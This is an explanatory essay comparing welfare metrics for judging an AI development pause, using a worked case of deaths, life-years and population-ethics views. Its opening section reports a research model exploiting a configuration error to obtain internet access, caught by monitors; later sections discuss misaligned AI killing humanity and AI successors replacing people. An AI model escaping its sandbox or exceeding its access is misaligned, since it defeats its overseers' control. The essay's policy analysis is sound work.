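# Which welfare metric should judge the costs and benefits of pausing AI development

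## What a pause is compared with and what has to be measured

A pause in AI development is a deliberate delay, of stated length, in building or deploying more capable AI. People who call for one fear that AI far more capable than humans could escape control and kill everyone, and they hope researchers would use the extra time to make it safer. But the same AI might cure diseases, stop ageing and make the world much richer, and some people who would otherwise have lived to see this would die during the delay.

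Economists and philosophers weigh such trade-offs with a welfare metric, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number so that an analyst can rank them. Some analysts count deaths, while others count years of life, years of life weighted for health, money, or the welfare of people not yet born. Two analysts who agree on every fact about AI can still reach opposite verdicts on a pause because they count different things. Health economists have argued over most of these measures for decades, usually when deciding which treatments a health service should fund.

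### What counts as a pause

"Pause" can refer to very different acts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped some of its work twice in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. From September 20 to October 1, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because its monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the company's own account of its precautions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI also held back models, including GPT-6.1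 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its safety standards. Holding back a model delays its deployment but lets research continue.

Companies disagree about whether such halts are needed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models, provided it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something far larger in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The bill counts as superintelligence any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Only the second measure is a pause, because the ban has no end date. An analyst would have to guess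 the length of the pause, which depends on how fast the new agency can write rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it has not become law.

How long a pause can last depends on who imposes it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that a leading developer acting alone can pause only until a competitor catches up, which at present means a few months. A government can pause for longer. A tightly enforced international agreement could last longest, and he worries that it might become a permanent ban. OpenAI has said it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

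The effect of a pause also depends on how the computing power is used. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper on pacing AI, distinguishes a pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers from one in which the power freed from capability research goes to safety research. Both could last a year and might look much the same from outside a company, but only the second uses computing power to make the next system less dangerous.

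### Two risky paths

Bostrom argues that pausing and going ahead are both dangerous, so a one-in-ten chance of extinction should not be compared with no chance of it. On that comparison, hardly anything could justify going ahead. About 170,000 people die every day, and a world without advanced AI still faces war, new bioweapons and whatever else people invent. He likens a launch (the deployment of AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease eventually will. Waiting for a better surgeon might be sensible, though the risk of dying from the disease builds up each day.

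The analogy holds up well as arithmetic but is weaker in two other respects. A patient accepts the risk on their own behalf, while a launch imposes it on eight billion people whose interests differ. Bostrom argues, for example, that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and the comfortable. A death in surgery also leaves the rest of humanity alive, whereas extinction means that no later generation is born. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, so his conclusions are about people alive today.

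The opposite mistake is to treat a pause as if it lost as much as never launching. A permanent ban would deny everyone the benefits of a successful launch, while a ten-year pause would deny them to the people who die in those ten years and delay them for everyone else. Even a strong argument that launching is better than never launching therefore does not show whether launching now is better than launching in ten years.

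### What an analyst has to estimate

The first thing to measure is how long the pause delays the launch, which may be less than the length of the pause. OpenAI's autumn halt lasted eleven days. If it had delayed a worldwide cure for ageing by eleven days, about 1.9 million people would have died in that time. It probably didn't cause that much delay, since OpenAI's rivals carried on and OpenAI could make up some of the lost time. Longer pauses may also delay the launch by less than their full length. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training is stopped, progress may be unusually fast once training resumes. That would shorten the delay, but Bostrom lists it as a danger because a sudden jump may be riskier than steady progress.

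The risk of catastrophe with and without the pause is the hardest input to estimate. Gan says that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. His model has two sources of danger. State hazard builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, and step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model. A pause stops the advances, but state hazard keeps building up, so a long pause with unproductive safety research could leave the total risk higher than before. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving work to less careful developers, secret programmes or the military. The estimate of risk after a pause has to account for all these effects.

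Published risk estimates also use different definitions of catastrophe. Gan's model uses a 75% probability of an irreversible loss of human control, taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and policy proposals for advanced AI. Bostrom's figure is the probability that AI causes human extinction, and he thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. An analyst who uses the 75% figure to calculate deaths will overstate them, perhaps by a lot.

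Deaths during the pause are much easier to estimate. At 170,000 a day, they come to about 62 million a year. That number should rise as populations age (U.S. Census Bureau, *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060*, 2026), though better ordinary medicine would reduce it.

The remaining quantity to measure is how much a successful launch would benefit those who live to see it. In its latest estimates, the World Health Organization put global life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2023 and healthy life expectancy, the years people live in good health, at 62.8 (Global Issues, *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says*, 2026). Better medicine could therefore improve about ten years of poor health per person, even without lengthening life. If medicine could also stop ageing, the gain would be many times larger, and for several metrics this assumption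 affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

### The metrics

The simplest metric is the number of deaths, which counts a death at age 90 the same as a death at age 9. Counting life-years (one life-year is one year lived by one person) gives more weight to the deaths of people with more years left to live.

Two measures from health economics account for illness as well as length of life. The quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, measured against a standard lifespan, so fewer DALYs are better.

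Government economists often prefer to measure welfare in money. The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is what people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. American regulators generally use a VSL of $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000, according to the economist Charles Jones, quoted in an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). The value of a statistical life-year, or VSLY, spreads a VSL over the years a person can expect to live, which makes saving a young person worth more than saving an old one.

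An analyst can add further rules to any of these. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less. Risk aversion here means valuing each extra year of life less the more years a person already has, so a gamble on an enormous lifespan is less attractive than getting its average number of years for certain. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

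The last question is whose welfare to count. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for particular people. Stricter and looser versions of this view treat future people differently. On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, including the welfare of people whose existence depends on what we do.

### The worked case and the break-even risk cut

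We can compare the metrics by applying each one to the same choice with the same inputs. The world can launch now at a 10% catastrophe risk, or pause for ten years and launch at a 5% risk. Catastrophe risk is the probability that the launch kills everyone alive at the time.

| | Launch now | Launch after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| People alive at the start | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Deaths before the launch | none | 680 million (8.3%) |
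| People alive at the launch | 8.2 billion | 7.52 billion |
| Catastrophe risk at the launch | 10% | 5% |
| Further life after a success | 1,400 years on average | 1,400 years on average |

The 1,400 years is Bostrom's figure for a world in which success ends ageing and people still die at the rate of healthy young adults. The 680 million is ten years of deaths at an assumed 68 million a year, set a little above today's 62 million to allow for ageing populations. At today's rate, the toll would be 620 million, or 7.6%.

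Bostrom's own model has a much higher death toll. It gives everyone the same mortality hazard (the chance per year that a living person dies) of 2.5%, because that produces an average of 40 remaining years. At that rate, 22% of people would die within ten years, compared with 8.3% in the worked case. His average is reasonable, but his model puts the deaths too early, since most people alive today are young enough to survive a decade easily. His results therefore make a wait of a few years look more harmful than it is.

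The inputs were chosen because they lie close to where the metrics disagree. About one person in twelve dies during the pause, and one in twenty of those who reach the launch avoids a death that the higher risk would have caused. Because these fractions are close, the answer can depend on how much weight a metric gives to an old person's death, a distant year or a future generation. If the pause cut the risk from 50% to 1%, nearly every metric would favour it, and if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, nearly every metric that counts only people alive today would reject it.

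The worked case is not a forecast. It halves the risk over ten years, a fall of about 7% a year. That is much slower than in Gan's scenario, where a company devotes all its computing power to safety research and halves the hazard in 2.9 months. But that figure is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so it is hardly more reliable than the worked case's. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after a very capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and more slowly after that. If he is right, anyone designing a pause should seriously consider one or two years before considering ten.

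The break-even risk cut gives a common scale for the results. It is the number of percentage points of catastrophe risk that a pause must remove to be worth its cost under a given metric. To find it, hold the risk of launching now at 10% and lower the risk after the pause until the metric scores the two options equally. Call that lower risk *q*. Then

break-even risk cut = 10% − *q*.

The pause in the worked case lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only under metrics with a break-even cut below 5 points. If the break-even cut is above 10 points, no ten-year pause could be worthwhile, because even a perfectly safe launch afterward would not make up for the wait. An analyst who rejects the 5% figure can substitute another and use the same break-even cut. Changing the 10% figure means recalculating the break-even cut, because people who die during the wait lose less when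 the launch is more likely to kill everyone.

Following Bostrom, the worked case treats the launch as a single event, though real deployment would probably come in stages. It also assumes that ordinary medicine does not improve during the pause, that no other disaster occurs, and that the launch's medical benefits reach everyone at once. A delay in those benefits would cause deaths on both paths, so it would change the comparison less than one might expect. The case initially leaves out births, so it counts all 680 million deaths among people alive at the start. This slightly overstates their losses, because some of the dead would be infants born during the pause.

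## Deciding whose welfare counts

An analyst has to decide whose welfare counts before choosing whether to measure it in deaths, years or money, because the first decision can outweigh all the others. In the worked case, the pause leaves people alive today worse off. Launching now gives each of them an expected 1,260 more years of life (a 90% chance of 1,400 years). Waiting gives them about 31 years less than that, because the deaths during the pause remove more expected years than the safer launch adds. But the pause also raises the chance that anyone lives after them from 90% to 95%. An analyst who counts only present people gives that increase no weight, but for one who counts everyone who might ever live, it could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

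### The total view

On the total view, as Lewis (2018) explains in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, fifty happy years for a new person are worth as much as fifty happy years added to an existing life. Extinction is then much worse than the deaths it involves. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents every later life. He expected most people to disagree.

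Whose welfare counts affects how an analyst reads a risk estimate. If only the remaining years of people alive today count, a 10% chance that an AI launch kills everyone is exactly as bad as the certainty that it kills a tenth of everyone. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, the probability of doom can therefore stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On the total view, killing a tenth for certain is far less bad than a 10% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors have descendants.

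*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many future lives there could be. Our local supercluster of galaxies has roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Counting minds that run on computers makes the loss far larger.

Bostrom concluded that this is a reason to put safety ahead of speed, even though it looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that removing one percentage point of existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing what civilisation could become) is worth a delay of over 10 million years. For comparison, one per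 cent of a billion years is 10 million years. At that rate, the five-point reduction in the worked case would justify a pause of 50 million years, and the pause lasts ten years. It would break even if it cut the risk by about a millionth of a percentage point.

The total view does not favour every pause. It judges a pause by the overall chance of survival, and something other than AI could destroy the world during the wait. The worked case assumes that no other disaster occurs. If other dangers carried a 0.54% chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would end them, ten years of waiting would cancel the whole gain. That rate is high compared with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which *Prudential Longtermism* (Gustafsson and Kosonen) cites, of a one in six risk of extinction over the next century. His estimate works out at about 0.18% a year even if none of the risk comes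 from AI. Still, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these background dangers against the risk of the launch and was surprised how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity.

The future may also not last long enough to be worth so much. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, challenges the idea that people who think extinction likely should care most about preventing it. Suppose that civilisation faces the same extinction risk every century and that each century it survives has value *v*. If the risk is high, civilisation probably won't survive for many centuries, so there is less future to save. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*, however high the risk is. Halving it would be worth half a century of civilisation, which is a lot but far from astronomical. This argument holds only if the danger continues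 after a successful launch of superintelligence. Bostrom expects well-behaved superintelligence to help against war and new bioweapons, and if he is right, later centuries would be much safer.

Many philosophers reject the total view because it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, any population of people with excellent lives is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living, because the larger population has more total welfare. This is a serious problem for the theory, but it has little bearing on the worked case, in which later generations live equally well on both paths.

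### Person-affecting views

Jan Narveson's 1973 article "Moral problems of population" is an early defence of the rival position. Philosophers often summarise his view as in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, a child who is never conceived has lost nothing. *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, cites Narveson for the claim that future or contingent people do not matter morally. It adds that extinction would still be terrible, because it would cut short the life of everyone then alive.

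Parfit's non-identity problem makes person-affecting views narrower than they first appear. Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive. A pause would change people's jobs, incomes and homes, and therefore who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, the people alive would be almost entirely different from those who would have been alive if AI had been launched immediately. Nobody in either group could complain about the choice that was made, because they would never have existed without it.

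Parfit showed how uncomfortable this is with the case of a country that uses up its natural resources, lives well for two centuries and leaves its descendants much poorer. Those descendants owe their existence to the policy. If their lives are worth living, it has harmed none of them, yet most people think it was wrong. Parfit concluded that we need moral principles that don't depend on harm to particular people. When Bostrom set out the person-affecting view in 2003, he accepted that, on that view, changing which future people exist provides no general moral reason for action.

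Someone could avoid this by holding that existing can be better for a person than never existing. A happy life would then benefit the person who has it, even if their existence depended on our choice, and the person-affecting view would be close to the total view. Gustafsson and Kosonen report that Bernard Williams, Parfit and John Broome deny that existence can be better for someone than non-existence, while Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that it can.

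Most people also think it wrong to create a child who will know only misery, but see no duty to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. Later generations will presumably include some people with terrible lives. If those lives count against an outcome and happy lives count for nothing, a better chance of having later generations makes the outcome worse, so the five points become a further reason not to pause. A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this result by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones but never add value on balance, in which case the five points would be worth zero.

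### Children born during the pause

About 130 million children are born each year, so there would be roughly 1.3 billion births during a ten-year pause. With the 7.52 billion survivors of today's population, about 8.8 billion people would be alive at the launch.

All of those children count on the total view, but none of them do if only people alive at the time of the decision count. In that case, a launch that killed everyone in year ten would count as 7.52 billion deaths, which would not include the deaths of children under ten.

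A less strict version counts everyone who will exist whatever we do. Lewis illustrates it with a bomb on a thousand-year timer. Its victims aren't born yet, but planting it still harms them, because they would have existed anyway. When the world is deciding whether to pause, this version leaves out most children who would be born during the pause. Apart from babies already on the way, different children would be born after an immediate launch, so the children of the pause exist only if the world pauses. By year ten, however, they exist whatever happens next, so they count in a decision about whether to wait another year, although they didn't count in the decision to pause.

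Counting only present people can reverse a verdict in the same way. Suppose that in year ten, one more year of safety work would lower the catastrophe risk from 5% to 4.25%. Suppose also that 70 million of the 7.52 billion older people would die during that year, but only 2 million of the 1.3 billion children, since few children die after infancy.

| Who counts | Deaths in the extra year | Expected years each, launching in year ten | Expected years each, waiting one more year |
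|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at the start of the pause | 70 million of 7.52 billion | 1,330.0 | 1,329.0 |
| People alive in year ten | 72 million of 8.82 billion | 1,330.0 | 1,330.6 |

A government that counts only the people alive today would schedule the launch for year ten. Its successor would apply the same principle to the people alive by then and decide to wait. The decision would change because the population had gained a billion people who can wait longer, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

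The differences in the table are small, but they could recur every year. Bostrom describes a political version of the problem. If the people who control deployment are never very old or very sick, waiting always suits them, and when the new date arrives, a new cohort may have its own reasons to delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

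Counting the population as of today has the opposite effect. Lewis points out that money spent on safety ten years from now protects fewer of the people alive today, because some will have died. An analyst who counts only present people will therefore care most about risks in the near future. Analysts should state the date on which they count the population and use it throughout.

### How much later generations have to be worth

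Let *F* be the value of all the later lives that a successful launch makes possible, in life-years per person alive today. The pause adds five percentage points to the chance of getting *F*, and it costs each present person 31 expected years. It is therefore worthwhile when

0.05 × *F* > 31, or *F* > 620.

Success would give each present person 1,400 years, and 620 years is about 44% of that. So pausing is better once the whole future of later generations counts for about 44% as much as present people's gain from success.

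That threshold is low. Across 8.2 billion people, it comes to about 5 trillion life-years. If future people also lived for 1,400 years, 3.6 billion of them, fewer than half the number alive today, would supply that total. Even if births fell to 3.6 million a year, under 3% of the present number, 3.6 billion people would be born in a thousand years.

The break-even risk cut falls quickly as later generations count for more:

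| Value of later generations, relative to present people's gain from success | Break-even risk cut |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| 44% | 5 points |
| The same | 3.5 points |
| 10 times as much | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.007 points |

An analyst can give each later person very little weight and still favour the pause. If 10²³ people each lived for 70 years, their lives would add up to about 600 billion times what present people stand to gain. Even at a trillionth of the normal weight, they would equal about 60% of that gain, which is above the 44% needed to favour the pause.

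Lundgren and Kudlek argued in a 2024 article that the far future rarely makes a practical difference to moral decisions. According to *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making*, a forum summary, they think the present and the next few generations are enough to show why existential risk is urgent. The worked case partly supports this view. Counting only present people does not justify the pause, but including the next few billion people does, without considering anyone a billion years ahead.

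The two sides of the table also explain why Bostrom wrote in 2003 that safety should come far ahead of speed, but in 2026 that delays should usually be short. The later paper counts only existing people, and Bostrom warns in a preface to the version he posted online that finding the best timeline all things considered would require weighing other important factors.

### Whether AI successors would carry value on

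So far, extinction has been taken to mean an empty future. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a forum post of January 26, argues that this assumption is wrong for a catastrophe caused by AI. A giant asteroid would leave a dead planet, but AI systems capable of killing everyone would presumably still be running afterwards, and they might build their own civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but he does not consider it astronomical waste in Bostrom's sense.

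Barnett (2024) laid some of the groundwork in an earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which compared three moral perspectives and found that only one clearly supported a long delay. That perspective holds that preserving the human species matters most. Barnett finds this view unconvincing.

To add this argument to the worked case, let *s* be the value of the AI civilisation as a share of the value of the human future it replaces. Preventing a catastrophe then saves only (1 − *s*) × *F*. If *s* is 90%, later generations must be worth ten times as much as before to justify a pause, or 4.4 times what present people stand to gain. If *s* is 100%, the five points are worth nothing, so only present people's 31 years count and the world should launch now.

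For anyone who expects a future on Bostrom's scale, a good AI civilisation isn't enough to justify launching. If *F* is a million times what present people stand to gain, pausing is still better even when AI successors achieve 99.9% of the value that humans would have. Barnett's argument requires the expected value of *s* to be extremely close to 100%, or above it. The most plausible way to defend that is to say that we have no idea whether AI successors would do better or worse than our descendants, so the two possibilities cancel out.

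His critics think we do have some idea. One worry is that the AI systems would not be conscious, in which case their civilisation might contain no welfare. Barnett replies that we have no good reason to think biology has a special quality computers could never reproduce. He may be right, but even a modest chance that the successors feel nothing lowers the expected value of *s*.

Other replies concern what the successors would want. A commenter on the earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argued that the kinds of beings that exist may matter much more than how many there are. The commenter cared about the preferences they themselves would endorse after reflection, and thought other humans who reflect are more likely to reach similar ones. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett in 2026, suspected that a single misaligned AI that had wiped everyone out would use the universe's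 resources poorly and might even cause vast suffering.

The AI systems in this scenario are also not a random sample of possible minds, because they have just killed eight billion people. That doesn't prove that they would treat one another badly, but it is some evidence against the idea that we have no more reason to expect bad treatment than good. The replacement argument also works only if AI systems outlast us. If people used AI to design a pandemic that killed everyone, and the AI could not keep its own power stations running, nothing would replace us.

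Barnett also argues that, even if a human future would be better, a delay has to make a lasting difference to the far future, and it may only postpone an inevitable handover to AI. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) approach the far future through "persistent states", conditions that tend to last once the world is in them. Extinction is the clearest example, but they also discuss choices between lasting states in which civilisation survives. A pause could affect the far future by preventing extinction, or by giving people time to make sure that an eventual handover goes to AI systems whose values they would endorse. If it does neither, Barnett is right that it gains nothing for later generations.

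He is also sceptical of any forecast over billions of years, since experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years. Guthmann answers that some broad predictions are easier than detailed ones. An observer five million years ago might have guessed that a species like ours would come to dominate chimpanzees, even without being able to foresee human history. The 44% threshold requires only an expectation that a few billion more people would be born if humanity survived, not a forecast over billions of years.

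Much of Barnett's opposition to a pause rests on his empirical estimates rather than on population ethics. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points but reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one, citing the deaths during the wait. The worked case falls between the two. But he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a delay would barely change the odds, because technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through use. The analogy is weak for extinction risk, because engineers could study a crashed aircraft and improve the next one, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI launch that killed everyone.

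### What people alive today have at stake

Leaving out later generations does not make extinction a minor concern. Lewis estimated in 2018 what it would cost to protect the 7.6 billion people then alive. Their average age was 38 and world life expectancy was 70.5, so he assumed each had 32.5 years left, or 247 billion years in total. He also assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would reduce that risk to 0.99%. In a single year, the project would save about 330,000 expected years of life.

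Dividing the cost by the life-years saved gives about $3,000 per life-year. Lewis reports a mean of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000, presumably because his model averages over uncertain inputs, some of which make the project much less effective. He concludes that this is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than extra healthcare spending in rich countries. Lewis says the estimate is rough, and the size of the risk reduction is largely a guess, but the estimate is enough to refute the idea that preventing extinction matters only on the total view.

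But it doesn't show that present people should want a pause. Lewis's project costs money but doesn't delay anything. Some of the same people would die because of a pause, and how much they would lose depends on how long they could otherwise have lived.

Gustafsson and Kosonen consider the possibility that people alive today could live for a very long time. They define the far future as everything after the next hundred years and ask under what conditions most of a living person's expected years would fall there. With a death rate of 0.13% a year, about that of Americans aged 30, someone who did not age could expect to live for about 770 years, with 93.7 of those in the next century and about 675 after it. If the same person would live for another 50 years without anti-ageing medicine, most of their expected years lie in the far future as long as the medicine has more than an 8% chance of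 working for them.

They then consider uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as a computer simulation. The numbers could be far larger in this case, because one person could have many copies. Their argument relies on several contested claims, including that a copy's survival matters to you as your own would, and that the welfare of your copies should be added together. By their reckoning, two copies that each live for three years are better for you than one that lives for four. Readers who doubt these claims can still accept the argument about ageing, which doesn't depend on them.

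A person-affecting view can give the far future great importance. In the worked case, about 93% of the years that success would give present people fall after the next century. But they benefit only if they are still alive at the launch. For this reason, Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction, while a believer in the total view should always put safety first. Gustafsson and Kosonen likewise conclude that their kind of longtermism supports taking greater existential risks with AI than the usual kind does, because faster progress makes life extension more likely to arrive in time.

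The two views would still disagree if a success made lives even longer. A present person has a 90% chance of reaching the long life that follows a success if the launch happens now, but about an 87% chance with the pause, because they must survive both the ten-year wait and the launch. The pause would therefore still be worse for present people if a success offered a million years instead of 1,400, and the cut in risk needed to break even would rise from 7.4 percentage points to 8.1.

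## Counting deaths

Counting deaths among people alive today requires only the population size, the number of ordinary deaths during a pause, and the risk of catastrophe with and without a pause.

### The argument that delay costs lives

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. AI much weaker than a superintelligence might help prevent all of these, and a pause on more capable systems need not stop anyone from using it. Slowing down could also save lives on balance if it made a catastrophe less likely, so "any" is too strong.

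A more careful version of the argument is that AI could speed up medical research. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI systems that could do the same work might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. If human researchers would have cured cancer in 2200, such systems might cure it within a few years of their arrival. Someone can accept this and still want AI to slow down because they think the risk of it killing everyone is too high. The argument shows that more people would die during a pause, but an analyst still has to compare those deaths with the lives a safer launch would save.

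### Barnett's calculation

Barnett made that comparison in 2025, in an exchange with Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety. In 2022, Nanda had argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that people could see why existential risk matters without thinking about future generations. He wrote that it was enough to believe AI had at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in his lifetime and biotechnology at least a 0.1% chance.

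Barnett applied the same approach to a pause. He assumed that each person had a 2% chance of being killed by AI and that a ten-year pause would halve it to 1%, which he considered optimistic. About 63 million people die each year, and forecasters expect about 74 million deaths in 2035, so he used 68 million a year. If AI-enabled medicine could have saved all of them, the pause would cause 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population. By his estimate, that is more than the combined death toll of the two world wars, the Mongol conquests and three of the deadliest wars in Chinese history.

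Launching at a 2% risk would cause 164 million expected deaths. A ten-year pause would result in more, because 680 million people would die during the wait even if the AI were then perfectly safe. Barnett correctly added that a two-year pause that halved the risk would also result in more expected deaths, because 136 million people would die during the wait and another 81 million, in expectation, at the launch.

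Nanda accepted most of the reasoning and disagreed mainly about how much a pause would reduce the risk. He agreed that, if future lives count for nothing, a pause is bad when it cuts the risk by less than about one percentage point a year. But his 1% was a lower bound that he thought easy to defend, and he expected a pause to cut the risk by notably more than that each year. He conceded that this higher estimate was more controversial, and he thought a true pause almost impossible anyway.

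The one-point rule is nearly exact. If *d* is the share of people who die during the pause, *p* the risk of launching now and *q* the risk afterwards, the pause leads to fewer deaths when

*p* − *q* > *d* × (1 − *q*).

The right-hand side is slightly smaller than *d* because some people who die during the wait would otherwise have died at the delayed launch. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations estimates from France's demographic institute, gives 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year. A one-year pause therefore has to remove a little under 0.8 percentage points of risk, or just over 0.8 at the higher death rate in the worked case.

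### The count in the worked case

Launching now at a 10% risk means 820 million expected deaths. With the pause, 680 million people die before the launch, and a 5% risk to the 7.52 billion survivors adds 376 million expected deaths, for a total of 1,056 million, which is 236 million more than launching now.

To break even, the pause would have to lower the risk to about 1.9%, a cut of 8.1 percentage points. A five-point cut would be worthwhile if safety researchers could achieve it in less than about six years and four months.

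*Guys I might be an e/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with the same pause and the same two risks. ("E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development.) The post assumes that very capable AI is 40 years away without a pause, that 60 million people die each year and that the population stays at 8 billion. It estimates 3.2 billion deaths without the pause and 3.4 billion with it. A commenter objected that the 200 million gap is only about 6% of the total, so tiny mistakes could reverse it.

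That overstates the problem, because 2.4 billion of the deaths occur in the first 40 years on both paths and cancel out. The pause then adds 600 million ordinary deaths and reduces expected deaths from AI by 400 million. The gap would be the same if the 40 years were 20. But the two sides would be equal if the pause cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points instead of five, and nobody can estimate the effect of a ten-year pause that precisely.

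### When to stop counting

The count so far has included no deaths after a successful launch. In the worked case, however, about one person in 1,400 still dies each year after success, so everyone alive today eventually dies on either path, and the totals depend on when the analyst stops counting.

| Years counted from today | Deaths if the launch is now | Deaths with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 846 million | 340 million |
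| 10, just after the delayed launch | 873 million | 1,056 million |
| 100 | 1,329 million | 1,501 million |
| 1,400 | 5,485 million | 5,553 million |
| 10,000 | 8,194 million | 8,194 million |

Over five years the pause looks far better, because the delayed launch has not happened yet. A government that considered only its own term could therefore justify postponing a dangerous launch every time it took office. Over periods long enough to include both launches, the pause is worse, but the gap shrinks to nothing as the period lengthens. Counting ordinary deaths after the launch also means the pause would not have to lower the risk quite as much. Over ten years, it would have to bring the risk down to 2.6% instead of 1.9%.

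Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many lives a public health measure would save. *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved* criticises the assumption that removing a harmful exposure permanently lowers yearly deaths by the number attributed to it, because the people it would have killed die later of something else. The paper recommends estimating the effect on life expectancy, which is simpler and more useful for public health.

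Suppose a launch were certain to kill everyone, and the only choice was whether it happened now or in ten years. Among people alive today, there would be 8.2 billion deaths either way, but waiting would give them almost 80 billion more years of life in total. A commenter on *Guys I might be an e/acc* raised a similar case. The post's method keeps the population constant, with births replacing deaths, so it counts 600 million more deaths with the delay than with immediate extinction. The post's author was willing to accept that sort of conclusion, but most people would surely take the ten years. An analyst can avoid the error in the worked case by fixing both the group of people and the end date in advance, but the two options would still tie because a death count leaves out how long people live before they die.

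### How many deaths AI would prevent, and how soon

The result also depends on the assumption that AI medicine prevents almost every death from launch day. Researchers designed Covid vaccines quickly, but testing, manufacturing and distributing them took much longer. Bostrom expects the same obstacles to slow the medical benefits of systems just short of full superintelligence. A superintelligence might verify drugs with fewer human trials and organise factories better, but it would probably still need some experiments on people. Effective treatments also don't reach everyone. About five million children die before their fifth birthday each year, many from illnesses that doctors already know how to prevent.

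The next table shows the worked case with slower or weaker medicine. It assumes 70 million ordinary deaths a year in the second decade, because today's population will be older by then, and does not account for any deaths that AI medicine could prevent once it arrives.

| What AI medicine does after a successful launch | Counted to | Deaths if the launch is now | Deaths with the pause | Break-even risk cut |
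|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents all ordinary deaths at once | Year 10 | 820 million | 1,056 million | 8.1 points |
| Prevents all of them, starting ten years after launch | Year 20 | 1,432 million | 1,721 million | 9.2 points |
| Prevents half of them at once | Year 10 | 1,126 million | 1,056 million | 4.1 points |
| Prevents half of them, starting ten years after launch | Year 20 | 1,747 million | 1,721 million | 4.6 points |

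A ten-year lag does not strengthen the case for the pause, because it applies to both launches. The pause still means ten more years without the new medicine, now in the second decade instead of the first. The break-even cut even rises a little, partly because some of the people a catastrophe would kill would have died before the medicine arrived. An analyst who included the lag but stopped counting at year ten would favor the pause, with 1,056 million deaths against 1,432 million without it, because the count would omit the second decade, when the pause adds deaths.

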